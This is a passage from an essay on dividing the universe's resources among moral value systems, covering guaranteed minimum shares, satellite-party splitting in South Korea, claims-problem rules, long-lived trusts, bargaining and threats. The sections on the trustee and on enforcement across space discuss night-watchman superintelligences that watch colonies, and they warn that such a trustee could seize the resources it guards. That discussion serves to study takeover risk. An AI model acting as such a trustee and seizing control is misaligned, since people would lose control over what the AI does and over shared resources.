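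Both major parties responded by setting up satellite parties that ran only for list seats, according to OxPol's *In the Orbit of Democracy*. A simplified example shows why this worked. Suppose a party's votes entitle it to 100 seats, but it has already won 110 districts, so it gets no compensatory seats. If its supporters give their list votes to a satellite that contested no districts, the satellite is also entitled to 100 seats but has none, so it appears badly underrepresented and qualifies for compensation.

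The main opposition party, which had opposed the reform, created its satellite first, and the Democratic Party followed. By Kim's count in *Satellite Parties of Democratic and United Party's Trick*, the satellites won 19 and 17 of the 47 list seats. The Justice Party, which had championed the reform, won 5, and two other small parties shared the remaining 6. The result was almost the same as the old system would have produced. After the election the satellites merged back into their parent parties. The Democratic Party's satellite had existed for just three months (The Diplomat, 2024).

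The Korean rule guaranteed nobody a minimum, so it is only partly comparable to floors. It is closer to the advance rule, because both rules reduce what a claimant is still due by what it already has. The satellite parties exploited this reduction by keeping existing seats and new claims in separate bodies. A value system could do the same if one branch took the floor early and another branch, with all the supporters, made its claim only when the trustee divided the residual. Inherited floors would block this, provided the registrar knew that the two branches were related.

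In Korea, the satellite parties were openly tied to their parent parties, but the election commission approved them anyway, and critics attacked it for doing so. A registrar needs to be able to recognise a satellite, and also needs the authority to refuse it even when it meets every formal requirement.

### Patterns across the cases

The next table compares how much each institution divides equally and who controls entry. The figure for the European Parliament comes from the Cambridge Compromise.

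| Institution | Part divided equally | Who admits new claimants |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 18% of seats | The existing member states |
| IMF | 5.5% of votes | The existing members |
| Dutch broadcasting, 2016 plan | About half the money, as basic budgets | The government, once an association has enough members |
| Italy's eight per thousand | None | The state, itself a beneficiary |
| US Senate | All seats | Congress |
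| South Korea's list seats | None, but small parties get compensation | The election commission |

The equal part ranges from nothing to everything, so the cases don't point to a natural size for a pool of floors. They do suggest that the equal part and control over entry affect each other. When every newcomer gets a large minimum, existing members have strong reasons to care who joins. The parties in Congress fought over each new state because it brought two senators whatever its population. A new IMF member brings almost nothing in basic votes, so those votes give existing members little reason to keep it out. Floors of a millionth would probably cause fewer fights over recognition than floors of 5%, whatever the applicants' merits.

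In most of the cases, the people who admitted claimants or changed the rules had an interest in the result. Existing members took a third of the European Parliament's reserve. South Korea had a separate election commission, but its independence did little good because no rule barred satellite parties. A neutral registrar and a well-drafted rule are therefore both necessary.

Existing claimants also resist even small losses. European politicians rejected a formula that would have taken 4 seats from Hungary, and agreed on a division only after a member's departure freed 73 seats. This favours settling the formula early, before anyone has a share to lose. It also favours a large residual, which can absorb later corrections without reducing anyone's share.

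How often groups split seems to depend mostly on how hard it is to split. No EU country has broken up to win seats, Dakota divided along an existing division, and South Korean politicians created parties that lasted a few months. Value systems resemble parties more than countries, because their supporters could quickly write a new creed. The founders should therefore expect splitting closer to South Korea's, especially among supporters of scope-sensitive systems.

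The best argument for small floors is that satiable value systems need only a small share. None of these cases tests it, because few of the claimants could be satisfied. States always want more votes and broadcasters always want more airtime, so even a generous minimum doesn't end the competition. Floors might work more smoothly among claimants who could be satisfied.

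## How should the residual be held and later divided?

In the invented case, the floors take 20% of all resources, so most of what each value system ends up with depends on how people divide the other 80%. A trustee could hold that residual for a million years and lose almost none of it to the expansion of space. The harder problems are keeping the trust intact for that long, funding the moral inquiry that would make waiting worthwhile, and preventing a deadlock by people who would benefit from one.

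### Does the floor count towards the final share?

Under the additive rule, a system keeps its floor on top of its share of the residual, while under the advance rule the floor counts towards its final share. The table compares the rules for one of four systems, each with a 5% floor, assuming that the other three have weights of at least 5% and that the drafter exempts floors from rescaling.

| Later weight | Additive rule | Advance rule |
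|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.6% | 5% |
| 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 35% | 33% | 35% |
| 60% | 53% | 60% |

A scope-sensitive system should prefer the additive rule if its expected weight is below 25%, and the advance rule if it is higher. Small systems gain most from the additive rule when their weight equals their floor. The choice barely matters for satiable systems, because 5% nearly satisfies them under either rule.

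Agreement on a rule should be easier before anyone knows the weights. Suppose a system's weight is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. It would get 9% or 41% under the additive rule and 5% or 45% under the advance rule. Both rules average 25%, so a linear system is indifferent between them. A system whose returns diminish even slightly at that scale prefers the additive rule because its range is narrower.

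For an agent who is hedging, the choice depends on how much she expects to trust her later credences. If she expects centuries of inquiry to make them reliable, she has little reason to give 6.6% of everything to a theory she then thinks is only 2% likely. If she expects to be nearly as confused as she is now, the additive rule's permanent bonus for unlikely theories makes more sense.

The advance rule also affects how much of its share each system has to wait for. A system with a final weight of 5% gets its whole share at the outset, while one with 35% waits for six sevenths of its share. If having resources early proved very valuable, a drafter could charge interest on the advance.

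### Who gains from waiting?

An agent with rational credences can't expect them to move in a particular direction. If J, the banker who divides her donations between moral theories, expected her credence in total utilitarianism to rise from 35% to 40%, she would already have reason to raise it. Under the additive rule, a linear system's expected share is therefore the same whether the trustee divides the residual today or in a thousand years.

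Suppose a long inquiry will produce a result either for or against utilitarianism. The result has an 80% chance of being favourable if utilitarianism is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. J then thinks a favourable result 41% likely, and it would raise her credence to 68.3%. An unfavourable one would lower it to 11.9%. On average her credence stays where it is:

$$0.41 \times 68.3\% + 0.59 \times 11.9\% \approx 35\%$$

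A satiable value system has more to lose from waiting. Without floors, worshippers whose credence is equally likely to move from 10% to 0% or to 20% would have an even chance of losing everything, in return for a second 10% they could hardly use, so they should want the division today. A floor of 5% removes nearly all of that risk, and so removes their reason to oppose a delay. This is probably the best argument for combining floors with a deferred division.

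The advance rule also makes waiting advantageous for small linear systems. A system with a weight of 5% gets 5% if the trustee divides the residual immediately. If the trustee waits and the weight is equally likely to move to 0% or 10%, the system gets either the 5% floor or 10%, which is 7.5% on average. The gain comes out of larger systems' shares, so we should expect proponents of small scope-sensitive systems to press for delay and proponents of large ones to press for a quick division.

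Dividing the residual early would also favor all the listed systems, because it would exclude views that nobody has thought of yet. J's four credences sum to 100%, which leaves nothing for such views. If she gives them 10% and reduces the others in proportion, utilitarianism's credence falls to 31.5%. Utilitarianism would get 33% of all resources if the residual were divided today among the listed systems, but 30.2% on average if it were divided later and new systems could join. J should still welcome new systems, because she wants the correct view to get a share even if it isn't on the list yet.

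### Why no system would pay for moral inquiry

Representatives of linear systems expect to gain nothing from inquiry under the additive rule, so they won't spend resources on it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post about uncertainty over values compared inquiry to a button that randomly raises some delegates' share of the votes in a moral parliament and lowers others'. No delegate expects to gain by pressing it, but working out what is right may be worth vast resources to the uncertain person.

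The invented inquiry shows how far apart the two can be. To keep it simple, treat utilitarianism's three rivals as a single theory with a credence of 65%. If J divides the residual by credence today, the fraction she expects to go to the correct theory is

$$0.35^2 + 0.65^2 = 54.5\%$$

After the inquiry she can expect 69.9%. She should be willing to give up as much as 22% of the residual to have the inquiry done, although neither theory's delegate would give up any.

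One solution is to have each delegate forecast the result as though her own theory were true. The utilitarian delegate would then expect credence in utilitarianism to reach 57% on average, and her opponent would expect credence in the rival theory to reach 77%, so both would vote to pay. Another reader worried that this fixes the conclusion in advance, but the delegates only make forecasts, and J still interprets the evidence herself. The two forecasts add up to 134%, so the delegates can't both be right.

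Real parties may not need this device, because people who are certain of a view often expect honest inquiry to confirm it. They would still have to agree on who conducts the inquiry and how its findings affect the weights.

The founders could also let the trustee use some of the residual for inquiry before anyone owns a share of it. This would be an exception to the rule that a trustee may not spend what it holds, so it would need a strict limit. By Ord's count, 22% of the residual is about 3.5 billion galaxies, which is far more than moral philosophy has ever needed.

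### Savings when credences change

If people learn gradually, the trustee could release the residual in parts, each divided by the latest weights. Lloyd's property rights theory, which gives each moral theory an imaginary agent with money in proportion to credence, raises the question of who should own unspent money when credences change. For example, suppose J's health agent spends its 60% at once and her climate agent saves its 40% for a better opportunity, but J's credence in the climate theory then falls from 40% to 20%.

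J could divide all unspent money by her new credences. The climate agent would keep a fifth of its savings, and the health agent would get the rest. The climate theory would end with 8% of the original money, even though J never thought it less than 20% likely. The climate agent, foreseeing this, would have spent the money early, even on poor opportunities.

If J left the savings alone, 40% of her money would go to a theory she now thinks 20% likely. It would be better to count what each agent has already spent. The health agent would then get another 20% of her money and the climate agent would keep 20%, which matches J's new credences. But if the climate agent had spent early instead, it would already have had twice its due, and J couldn't recover the difference.

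The same danger limits how much a trustee should release early. Suppose the trustee releases a fraction $a$ of the residual when a system's weight is $w$. The system receives $aw$ of the residual, which counts against its later share, so it has received too much if its weight later falls below $aw$. If the trustee releases a tenth when utilitarianism's credence is 35%, utilitarianism will have received too much only if its credence later falls below 3.5%. If the trustee releases half, a fall to 17% would be enough.

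### The space plan in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, gives an example of staged release. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay it until 2040. Superintelligent AIs then advise governments on how to settle space. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the project, the team moved this part from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

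*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* describes the main terms, under which people receive claims to space that they may trade for assets on Earth. Such trades would let the wealthy end up in control. The terms also give a tenth of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic, and releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

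How much a waiting period would help depends on how quickly people get richer. *Introducing Plan A* reports that in the scenario each person's yearly dividend from AI rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If all the reachable galaxies together were worth about as much as everything people own today, one galaxy would cost roughly $25,000, which is a year's dividend in 2033 but less than six days' dividend in 2035. The price would probably rise too, but people who aren't desperate for money can hold out for a good one. A very low price would also be risky for buyers, because a later government might declare the sales unfair and reverse them.

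The suggested timetable can't continue in the same pattern for long. If each release came ten times later than the one before, the ninth would come after a billion years, when the expansion of the universe would have put roughly 15% of the galaxies reachable today out of reach. The tenth would come after ten billion years, when most of them would be out of reach. A trustee on that timescale would have to release the farthest galaxies first.

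The critique defends its ban on sales by noting that the law already prevents people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits. It argues that galaxies that can't be sold would probably not lie idle, since an owner with no better idea could mine the galaxy and send the output home.

The critique also suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and letting some future competition or civic process assign each later shell of the same thickness. The first shell contains millions of stars but less than a billionth of a trillionth of the reachable volume, so nearly everything would remain unallocated. There would be about 16.5 million shells. If a new one opened every thousand years, the boundary would move outwards at the speed of light, so no ship could catch up with it. People could also fix a bad procedure between rounds, which they can't do after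 a single permanent division.

Both the plan and its critic divide space among persons, so a value system's share would in effect depend on how many persons hold it. This would bring back the usual copying problem before each new round, since a value system could increase its share by making copies of its adherents.

### When two steps give the same result as one

The number of releases can change the final shares even if nobody's weight changes. Economists study this in claims problems, where people divide an amount too small to meet every claim in full. Suppose there are 90 units, and worshippers claim 10, preservationists 40 and utilitarians 100. A trustee could hand out all 90 at once, or hand out 45, subtract what each group received from its claim, and then hand out the other 45.

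| Rule | 90 at once | 45 and then 45 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to claims | 6, 24, 60 | 6, 24, 60 |
| Equal payments, up to each claim | 10, 40, 40 | 10, 40, 40 |
| The Talmud rule | 5, 20, 65 | 7.5, 30, 52.5 |

The Talmud rule, which economists derived from examples in the Jewish legal text, gives claimants equal amounts until each has half of what it claims. Once everyone has half, the rest goes to whoever is still owed the most. Dividing in two steps restarts the process with smaller claims, which leaves the utilitarians with 12.5 fewer units. The rule lacks a property economists call "composition up", so whoever sets the timetable can move resources from one system to another.

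One guaranteed minimum used in claims problems is the minimal right, which is whatever would be left for a claimant after everyone else received their full claims. Here it is 40 for the utilitarians and zero for the others, so it protects the largest claimant, whereas equal floors mainly help small ones. Another minimum guarantees each of three claimants a third of its claim or a third of the whole amount, whichever is smaller. This gives 3.3, 13.3 and 30, and every division in the table gives the claimants at least these amounts.

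Paying a minimum first can also change the result. If the utilitarians get their minimal right of 40 and the trustee divides the other 50 in proportion to the remaining claims, the final amounts are 4.5, 18.2 and 67.3. This guarantee changes the proportional rule's result, though dividing in stages does not. The Talmud rule still gives 5, 20 and 65 with the guarantee, but dividing in stages can change its result.

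The advance rule subtracts the first payment from the claim, so floors smaller than every weight leave the final shares unchanged. The additive rule leaves the claim as it was, so the floors have a lasting effect on the final shares. Further releases need not add to that effect. If a fifth of every release were divided equally and the rest by weight, each value system's total would be the same for any number of releases, as long as the weights didn't change.

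### Who could hold the residual, and for how long

Over a thousand years, the trust would lose almost nothing to the expansion of space, and a star like the Sun would use up only a ten-millionth of its life. The greater risk is that the trust collapses and somebody seizes the residual. The table shows how likely the trust is to survive if the risk of collapse is the same every year.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Survives a century | Survives a millennium |
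|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The record of arms control suggests that 0.01% is optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before a suspension in 2023 and final expiry in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. It also says that a US–China agreement on AI would probably fall apart if the parties spent fifty years doing nothing with it. A trust over the galaxies might last longer if most parties had already received satisfying floors, but nobody has tested this.

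Founders could also plan to replace the first arrangement. When governments set up the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, they signed interim agreements that gave the United States a majority stake, and in 1973 they replaced these with permanent ones that reduced its control. The United States initially had a large technical lead, and other countries accepted its dominance partly because the terms were temporary. But a country that could settle space alone would have less reason to renegotiate than Intelsat's members, who needed each other's telephone traffic.

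Advanced AI might be a more durable trustee than a treaty organisation. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a US–China treaty centred on a superintelligence, whose very limited duties would include preventing premature claims to space. The term "night-watchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, a government that protects people's rights and does little else.

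Forethought's proposed surveillance aboard every probe relies on watchmen of this kind. Each watchman would stay more powerful than the colony around it and stop any new probe that didn't carry a copy of the watchman. It would accept changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, so it could carry out a division that people agreed on long after launch. Once every reachable star system had settlers and the galaxies had drifted out of contact, the watchmen could switch themselves off.

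A fault shared by every watchman would be disastrous, since they could all overpower the people they guarded. Varied designs would reduce that danger but raise the chance that at least one was defective. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the watchmen could enforce only a narrow code. Its essay *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, partly because a whole army and economy could be loyal to one person. A trustee able to protect 80% of the universe could also seize it, and guaranteed minimum shares would not prevent that.

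The trustee could launch probes to a galaxy before anyone knows who will own it, then send instructions by radio, which travels faster than any probe. If reach is proportional to speed, probes at 99% of light speed could travel 99% as far as light can. Instructions could leave about 165 million years after the probes and still reach the farthest probes. But a badly designed probe would be almost impossible to recall, so it seems wiser to follow Forethought's suggestion and delay launches until people have thought carefully about the design.

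### Using a floor to win the residual

Floors take effect long before the final division, so their holders can use them to influence it. In the invented case, each percentage point of weight is worth 0.8% of all resources, or 160 million galaxies. A scope-sensitive system with a floor of a billion galaxies could sensibly spend 100 million of them on missionaries, copies or superhuman advocates if this raised its weight by one point. Its rivals would have to do the same, and much of the floors' resources could be spent on campaigning.

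Smaller floors don't solve this, because a persuasive AI could probably run on a tiny fraction of one star's output. The unfairness would be worst if some systems could use their floors early and others had to wait. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* raises a similar worry about people who use their first allocation to enhance themselves before the next round. It suggests making an adjustment to keep later rounds fair but doesn't specify what it would be.

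Distance is a more promising safeguard. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so nothing could come back from a floor there for at least five million years. If the founders put floors for scope-sensitive systems that far out and set the final division within a few thousand years, those floors could not affect the vote. The founders would also have to stop people from borrowing against distant floors, because a lender could supply resources near Earth immediately. Linear systems also need nearby resources for bargaining, so the founders could leave each system a modest amount nearby and place the rest far away.

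Preservationists would be at a disadvantage whatever the distances, because using their floor in a campaign would spoil what it is meant to preserve.

### Floors as the fallback in bargaining

The founders could leave the division of the residual to negotiation. The result would then depend heavily on what each party gets if talks fail. Suppose everyone would be left with only their floor. A weighted version of Nash bargaining, in which parties with larger weights count for more, chooses the final shares $x_i$ that maximise

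$$\prod_i (x_i - f_i)^{w_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the floor of system $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. If the systems are linear and want incompatible things, each system's gain over its floor must be proportional to its weight. The gains add up to the residual, $1-F$, so

$$x_i = f_i + (1-F)\,w_i$$

which is the additive rule. Founders who like bargaining but fear its cost and delay could therefore adopt the additive rule directly. In the ordinary version of Nash bargaining every party counts equally, and the same four systems would get 25% each. The weights matter only if the founders write them into the procedure.

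Satiable systems get less from this kind of bargaining. Suppose two systems have equal weight and a floor of 5% each. The utilitarians value resources linearly, while the worshippers reach half of their maximum value with a millionth of all resources. The worshippers end up with about 22% and the utilitarians with 78%. In practice, if a deal needs everybody's consent, the worshippers could hold out for more because they would lose almost nothing by walking away, but they might not bother because a larger share would add almost nothing for them.

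The fallback also has to be believable. Today the last resort in disputes between great powers is war, and each side's prospects in a war influence what it will accept. A night-watchman that prevented war would need to provide a different fallback. On Earth that could be existing property rights, but nobody owns the galaxies. A power that expected to win a race for them would object to any fallback that gave it less, including equal floors with nothing more.

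Floors are an even worse fallback when some parties want the residual left unused. A trustee who may not use the residual leaves it empty, as people who want nature untouched would prefer. If talks fail, they get their 5% floor and another 80% of the universe stays untouched. No division could offer them more than that 85%, so they should reject every proposal.

### If nobody ever agrees

The founders therefore need a default that takes effect without further consent. The table shows how much of the universe would be used the way each of the four systems prefers under five possible defaults. The divisions by weight use the additive rule.

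| Default | Common-sense flourishing | Total utilitarianism | Untouched nature | Tradition of worship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trust continues forever | 5% | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Equal division | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Division by credence | 37% | 33% | 17% | 13% |
| Division by headcount | 61% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 21% |
| The trust dissolves | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If the trust dissolved, the residual would go to whoever could take it. Forethought describes how the resulting race might waste resources. Rivals could burn the energy of whole stars to send more probes at slightly higher speeds, and the winners might be "locust" value systems that care only about acquiring more. It is unclear how much energy a race would consume, but the prospect of one would give every fast-growing party a reason to let the talks fail.

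Governments have already begun to position themselves to use resources in the solar system. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it leaves much unsettled about who may use the resources there. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that President Trump called space a frontier for all humanity while asserting America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into a more lasting advantage by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. A trust over distant galaxies would be of little use if one party had already used the asteroids and the Sun's energy to become stronger than everyone else combined.

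Automatic division on a fixed date looks like the safest default. It stops preservationists from winning by stalling, and no one can get a larger share by racing to claim resources first. Parties who like their default share could still refuse to negotiate, but they couldn't prevent the division, and any deal they accepted would have to leave them at least as well off. Most of the useful deals would be trades of near galaxies for distant ones or of certainty for risk, which people can make as easily after the division as before.

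The default needs weights that are available when the date arrives. An agent who is hedging can use her credences at that time. Parties with settled values would need a formula from the start, such as a headcount with a fixed limit on copies, because a default that required them to agree on weights would fail for the same reason the talks did. They could let a large majority change the formula, and otherwise keep it.

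The date depends mostly on how long people think the trust can last. If the trust has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of losing the residual to a seizure is about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium. A date about a hundred years away, which only a large majority could vote to postpone, seems reasonable unless the first century shows that the trust is much safer than that. Under that rule, preservationists would need other people's votes to keep the galaxies empty.

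## What about values that depend on how others use their shares?

A guaranteed minimum share gives a value system control of its own galaxies but no say over anyone else's. That suits worshippers who want temples and utilitarians who want to fill their stars with happy people. It does much less for people who want nature left alone, who want certain acts never to happen, or who want above all to prevent suffering, because most of what they care about happens in galaxies that others control.

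So far, the value a system gets has depended only on its own share. To cover these harder cases, write $s_j$ for the share that system $j$ controls, and $a_{ij}$ for how good system $i$ considers each unit of resources that $j$ uses in its own way. The total value to system $i$ is then

$$V_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,s_j$$

For a linear system that cares only about its own share, $a_{ii}$ is 1 and all the other terms are zero. In the hard cases, some of the other terms are negative and can easily outweigh $a_{ii}$.

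### Untouched nature in the invented case

Under the additive rule with credences as weights, preservationists end with 17% of all resources and the other three systems with 83%. Suppose preservationists value an untouched galaxy at 1 and a settled one at $-d$. If the other systems settle everything they own, the preservationists' total is

$$17 - 83d$$

which is negative once $d$ is above about 0.2. So if they think a settled galaxy is even a quarter as bad as an untouched one is good, they lose more from the others' shares than they gain from their own.

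Whether preservationists gain or lose from the scheme depends on what would happen without it. If people would otherwise race to settle everything, preserving 17% is a great improvement. If people would otherwise stay at home, preservationists lose 83% of the universe. They could reasonably feel that they had lost in either case, even if $d$ were zero, because every distant galaxy is untouched now and their 17% merely stays that way.

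What satiable systems do with galaxies they don't need also matters. The table assumes that common-sense flourishing and the tradition of worship can each use only a negligible fraction of their shares.

| What happens to the satiable systems' surplus | Untouched | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| The owners settle it anyway | 17% | 83% |
| The owners sell it, and the other two systems buy in proportion to their shares | 34% | 66% |
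| The owners leave it alone and may not sell it | 67% | 33% |

Preservationists therefore have a strong reason to support a ban on selling surplus galaxies, although it would also block many useful trades. They should also prefer a satiable rival to a scope-sensitive one, because an owner who never visits a galaxy preserves it as well as a preservationist could.

### Suffering and forbidden acts

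The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) discusses views that give extreme suffering lexical priority, meaning that preventing it comes before every lesser concern, so no amount of happiness can make up for it.

People with suffering-focused values have little use for galaxies of their own. An empty galaxy contains no suffering, so owning it helps only by keeping it from someone who would allow suffering there. If suffering would otherwise occur evenly across all galaxies, a 5% floor prevents 5% of it. A rule that cut suffering everywhere by 6% would do more, and one that cut it by 99% would be as good as owning 99% of the universe. These people should gladly trade their whole floor for a fairly modest rule of this kind.

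Someone who believes that nobody anywhere may own slaves, create artificial minds or insult a god gets very little from a share of a few million galaxies where nobody does these things, because others can still do them elsewhere. This problem doesn't arise for rules that apply only to a person's own conduct. Someone who believes that they must never lie can obey that rule with any share, or with none, whatever other people do.

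Founders could easily overlook such systems, because giving everybody a floor looks like equal treatment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes a similar danger among agents who can never meet but try to benefit one another's values. If each of them looks for the most obvious way to help, they will mostly help value systems that are easy to benefit. The post suggests considering how much is commonly at stake for each system and giving extra weight to those that are hard to benefit, which makes the rare chances to help them a great deal especially important. For floors, this would mean giving suffering-focused systems extra influence over the rules on how others use their shares, since a larger floor would be nearly useless to them.

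### Threats

A guaranteed minimum share also lets its holder harm what other people value. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought imagines that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Both would expect to gain from a trade, but after a threat Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice in it, whether or not he gives in.

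People who care about harm wherever it happens are the most vulnerable to this extortion, since Alice cannot use her galaxies to threaten somebody who doesn't care what happens in them. They may also be less willing to make threats themselves. Forethought warns that people with the correct moral view could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

Carried-out threats would be worse. Suppose that, on some view, a unit of resources spent on deliberate harm is $k$ times as bad as a well-used unit is good. If a fraction $t$ of all resources goes to harm and people use the rest well, the total value is

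$$(1-t) - kt = 1 - (1+k)\,t$$

This reaches zero at $t = 1/(1+k)$. Harm must take up half of all resources to cancel the good when $k$ is 1, but only about 1% when $k$ is 100. If extreme suffering has lexical priority, no finite $k$ is large enough, and a single carried-out threat could matter more than everything else in the universe.

Forethought gives three reasons why harms might count for so much. Some views give suffering more weight than happiness. Others put a limit on how good the world can be but none on how bad it can be, and count the two separately. And some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would compensate for them.

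The second of these reasons is a problem for satiable systems, which until now have looked easy to satisfy. A millionth of all resources might bring such a system to 95% of the good it can have, while harm done with other shares pushes its total far below zero. The table gives Forethought's assessment of whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly great future if each kind of view is correct.

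| Kind of view | A small but meaningful share goes to carried-out threats | People prevent such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Limited value, with goods and bads counted together and bads not especially heavy | Likely | Likely |
| Limited value, with heavy bads | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Limited value, with goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and possibly worse than nothing | More hopeful |
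| Unlimited value, bads not especially heavy | Uncertain | Still doubtful |
| Unlimited value, with heavy bads | Unlikely | Still doubtful |

These judgements rest on little research. Forethought says it has not looked into threats in much depth, and that there is little public writing on them, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

Every extra floor creates another party who might make threats. If each of $n$ holders independently has a probability $p$ of being willing and able to make them, the chance that at least one holder is willing and able is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, that chance is 2% for twenty holders and 63% for a thousand. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought uses a related model of "destroyers", powerholders who would wreck most of the future's value if they could. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and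 one in 100 million is a destroyer. In the model, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 of them and does harm after that. Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage, since the others could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

This is an argument against the thousand tiny floors, even though they would use few resources. A floor's size does limit what its holder can do. If $k$ were 100, somebody who devoted a millionth of all resources to harm would lower the total by only about 0.01%, but if $k$ were a million, the same floor could cancel all the good in the universe. Views that weigh harm very heavily may therefore prefer a few floors, held by those unlikely to cause harm, over many small ones.

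Having no guaranteed minimum shares would be a gamble for these values. A single ruler of the universe would have no one left to extort, but could be cruel without anyone being able to intervene.

### Limits on use

The founders could prohibit a short list of uses for every share and let holders do anything else with theirs. The watchmen in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* would enforce three rules: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical suffering. The *AI 2040* scenario has rules against slavery and torture.

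These rules would give people with suffering-focused values much of what they want, but not all of it. The suffering on a single cruel planet might not count as astronomical, but somebody who gives extreme suffering lexical priority would still regard it as a catastrophe. People who want to forbid something else everywhere get nothing from them unless their prohibition is on the list, and the same is true of preservationists.

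Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario argued about whether such rules were enough. One called them nowhere near sufficient and not very well defined. Another replied that the obvious alternative to letting people live as they like is an all-out war over values, and that after centuries of religious wars, mutual toleration had worked better than most other arrangements. That second reader also suggested that the scheme might guarantee people a right to leave, and thought a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write. A right to leave would protect adults who knew they had somewhere to go, but not animals or digital minds designed never to want to complain.

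How much a value system loses under a limit depends on whether the limit forbids a by-product or the use itself. Suppose that the utilitarians, who have 33% of all resources, could rule out extreme suffering by giving up 1% of the value of their share. They would lose a third of a percentage point. By contrast, they would lose 16.5 points under a rule that everybody must leave half of their galaxies untouched. If everyone had been planning to settle all they owned, that rule would raise the untouched part of the universe from 17% to 58.5%. The satiable systems would lose very little, so almost the whole burden would fall on the utilitarians.

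### Paying others to refrain

Supporters of a value system could also offer others resources in exchange for restraint. Forethought points out that if most people care little about digital minds but could improve those minds' lives while giving up little, a minority that does care could bargain for a large improvement.

Suppose a suffering-focused system has a floor of 5%, and the other systems would have to spend 2% of their resources to remove all suffering from their galaxies. Compensating them would take 1.9% of all resources. The suffering-focused system would have 3.1% left, and it would have removed all suffering instead of a twentieth of it.

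Preservationists can't make the same deal with linear utilitarians. A utilitarian who leaves a galaxy empty gives up its full value to them, so they would want at least one other galaxy in return, and the preservationists would save one galaxy only by giving up another. Preservationists would do better to approach satiable owners, who might promise to leave distant galaxies alone in return for very little, although utilitarians would be bidding for the same galaxies.

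Side payments reward people for having harmful plans. Somebody who never meant to keep animals could extort payment by announcing plans to fill a galaxy with factory farms. The founders could allow payment only for reducing harm below the level the recipient would have caused without the prospect of payment, but nobody can observe that level. If a practice was common long before the scheme, that is decent evidence that people sincerely plan to continue it. It therefore seems sensible to allow payments for changing established practices and to ban deliberate cruelty. A ban would also protect victims whether or not anyone could afford to pay for their safety.

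### Enforcement across space

Limits and payments do little unless someone can enforce them, and punishment from another galaxy could come millions of years too late. Violations are also close to certain at this scale. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a society that created vast suffering, about twenty would.

Forethought therefore wants each watchman to prevent violations as they are attempted. This would also deal with the worst threats, because nobody needs to pay Alice not to do something the watchman would stop. Punishment afterwards would leave her threat credible if she didn't mind being punished. Threats too small to break the code would remain possible.

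The watchman would have to inspect what people's computers were doing, because from space a computer full of blissful minds probably looks much like one running copies of a particular person, and presumably much like one full of minds in agony. Forethought expects that watchmen might also have to monitor every large industrial site, and accepts that this would make the future worse for people with certain ideals of freedom, self-determination or privacy. A value system built around those ideals is therefore another hard case, since the surveillance would extend into its own share. Forethought would vary how strictly the watchmen check, since a few people evading galactic taxes would do little damage, but even one person able to destroy the universe would be unacceptable.

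The systems would also disagree about when enforcement should end. Forethought would let the watchmen switch off once the galaxies drift out of contact, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. It concedes that suffering within a galaxy could still go unchecked, and thinks the vast majority of all lives might come after contact ends. Suffering-focused systems would want permanent watchmen, because they would otherwise lose their protection just before they needed it most, while those that prize liberty would want a fixed end date.

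### Who would set the limits?

The nightwatchman proposal leaves open how people would choose the prohibitions. Giving every value system a veto would not work, because preservationists would forbid settlement, and utilitarians, who count unused stars as a terrible waste, could just as reasonably forbid leaving a galaxy empty.

The founders could instead require a large majority for any prohibition, such as 90% of the weights. If the weights are credences, common-sense flourishing, utilitarianism and preservation each have enough weight to block a prohibition. If the weights are headcounts, flourishing has 70% and the tradition of worship has 20%, so together they have enough to outlaw both the utilitarians' and the preservationists' ideal uses of a galaxy.

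It would help to add a second condition, that no prohibition may reduce the value of a recognised system's own share to that system by more than, say, 5%. A ban on extreme suffering that reduced the value of the utilitarians' share by 1% would be allowed. A rule that half of every share must stay empty would not be, nor would a ban on whatever kind of life the utilitarians thought best. This condition offers no protection against systems that exist to hurt people, so the founders would have to refuse to recognise those systems at the start.

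Any such test gives up some neutrality, because somebody has to judge how much each system loses under a prohibition, choose the 5% figure, and decide that a preservationist's distress at settled galaxies matters less than a utilitarian's distress at empty ones. But a scheme without limits is not neutral either, because it favours value systems that care only about what happens within their own share. The founders can at least apply one published test to every system and admit that preservationists do badly under it.

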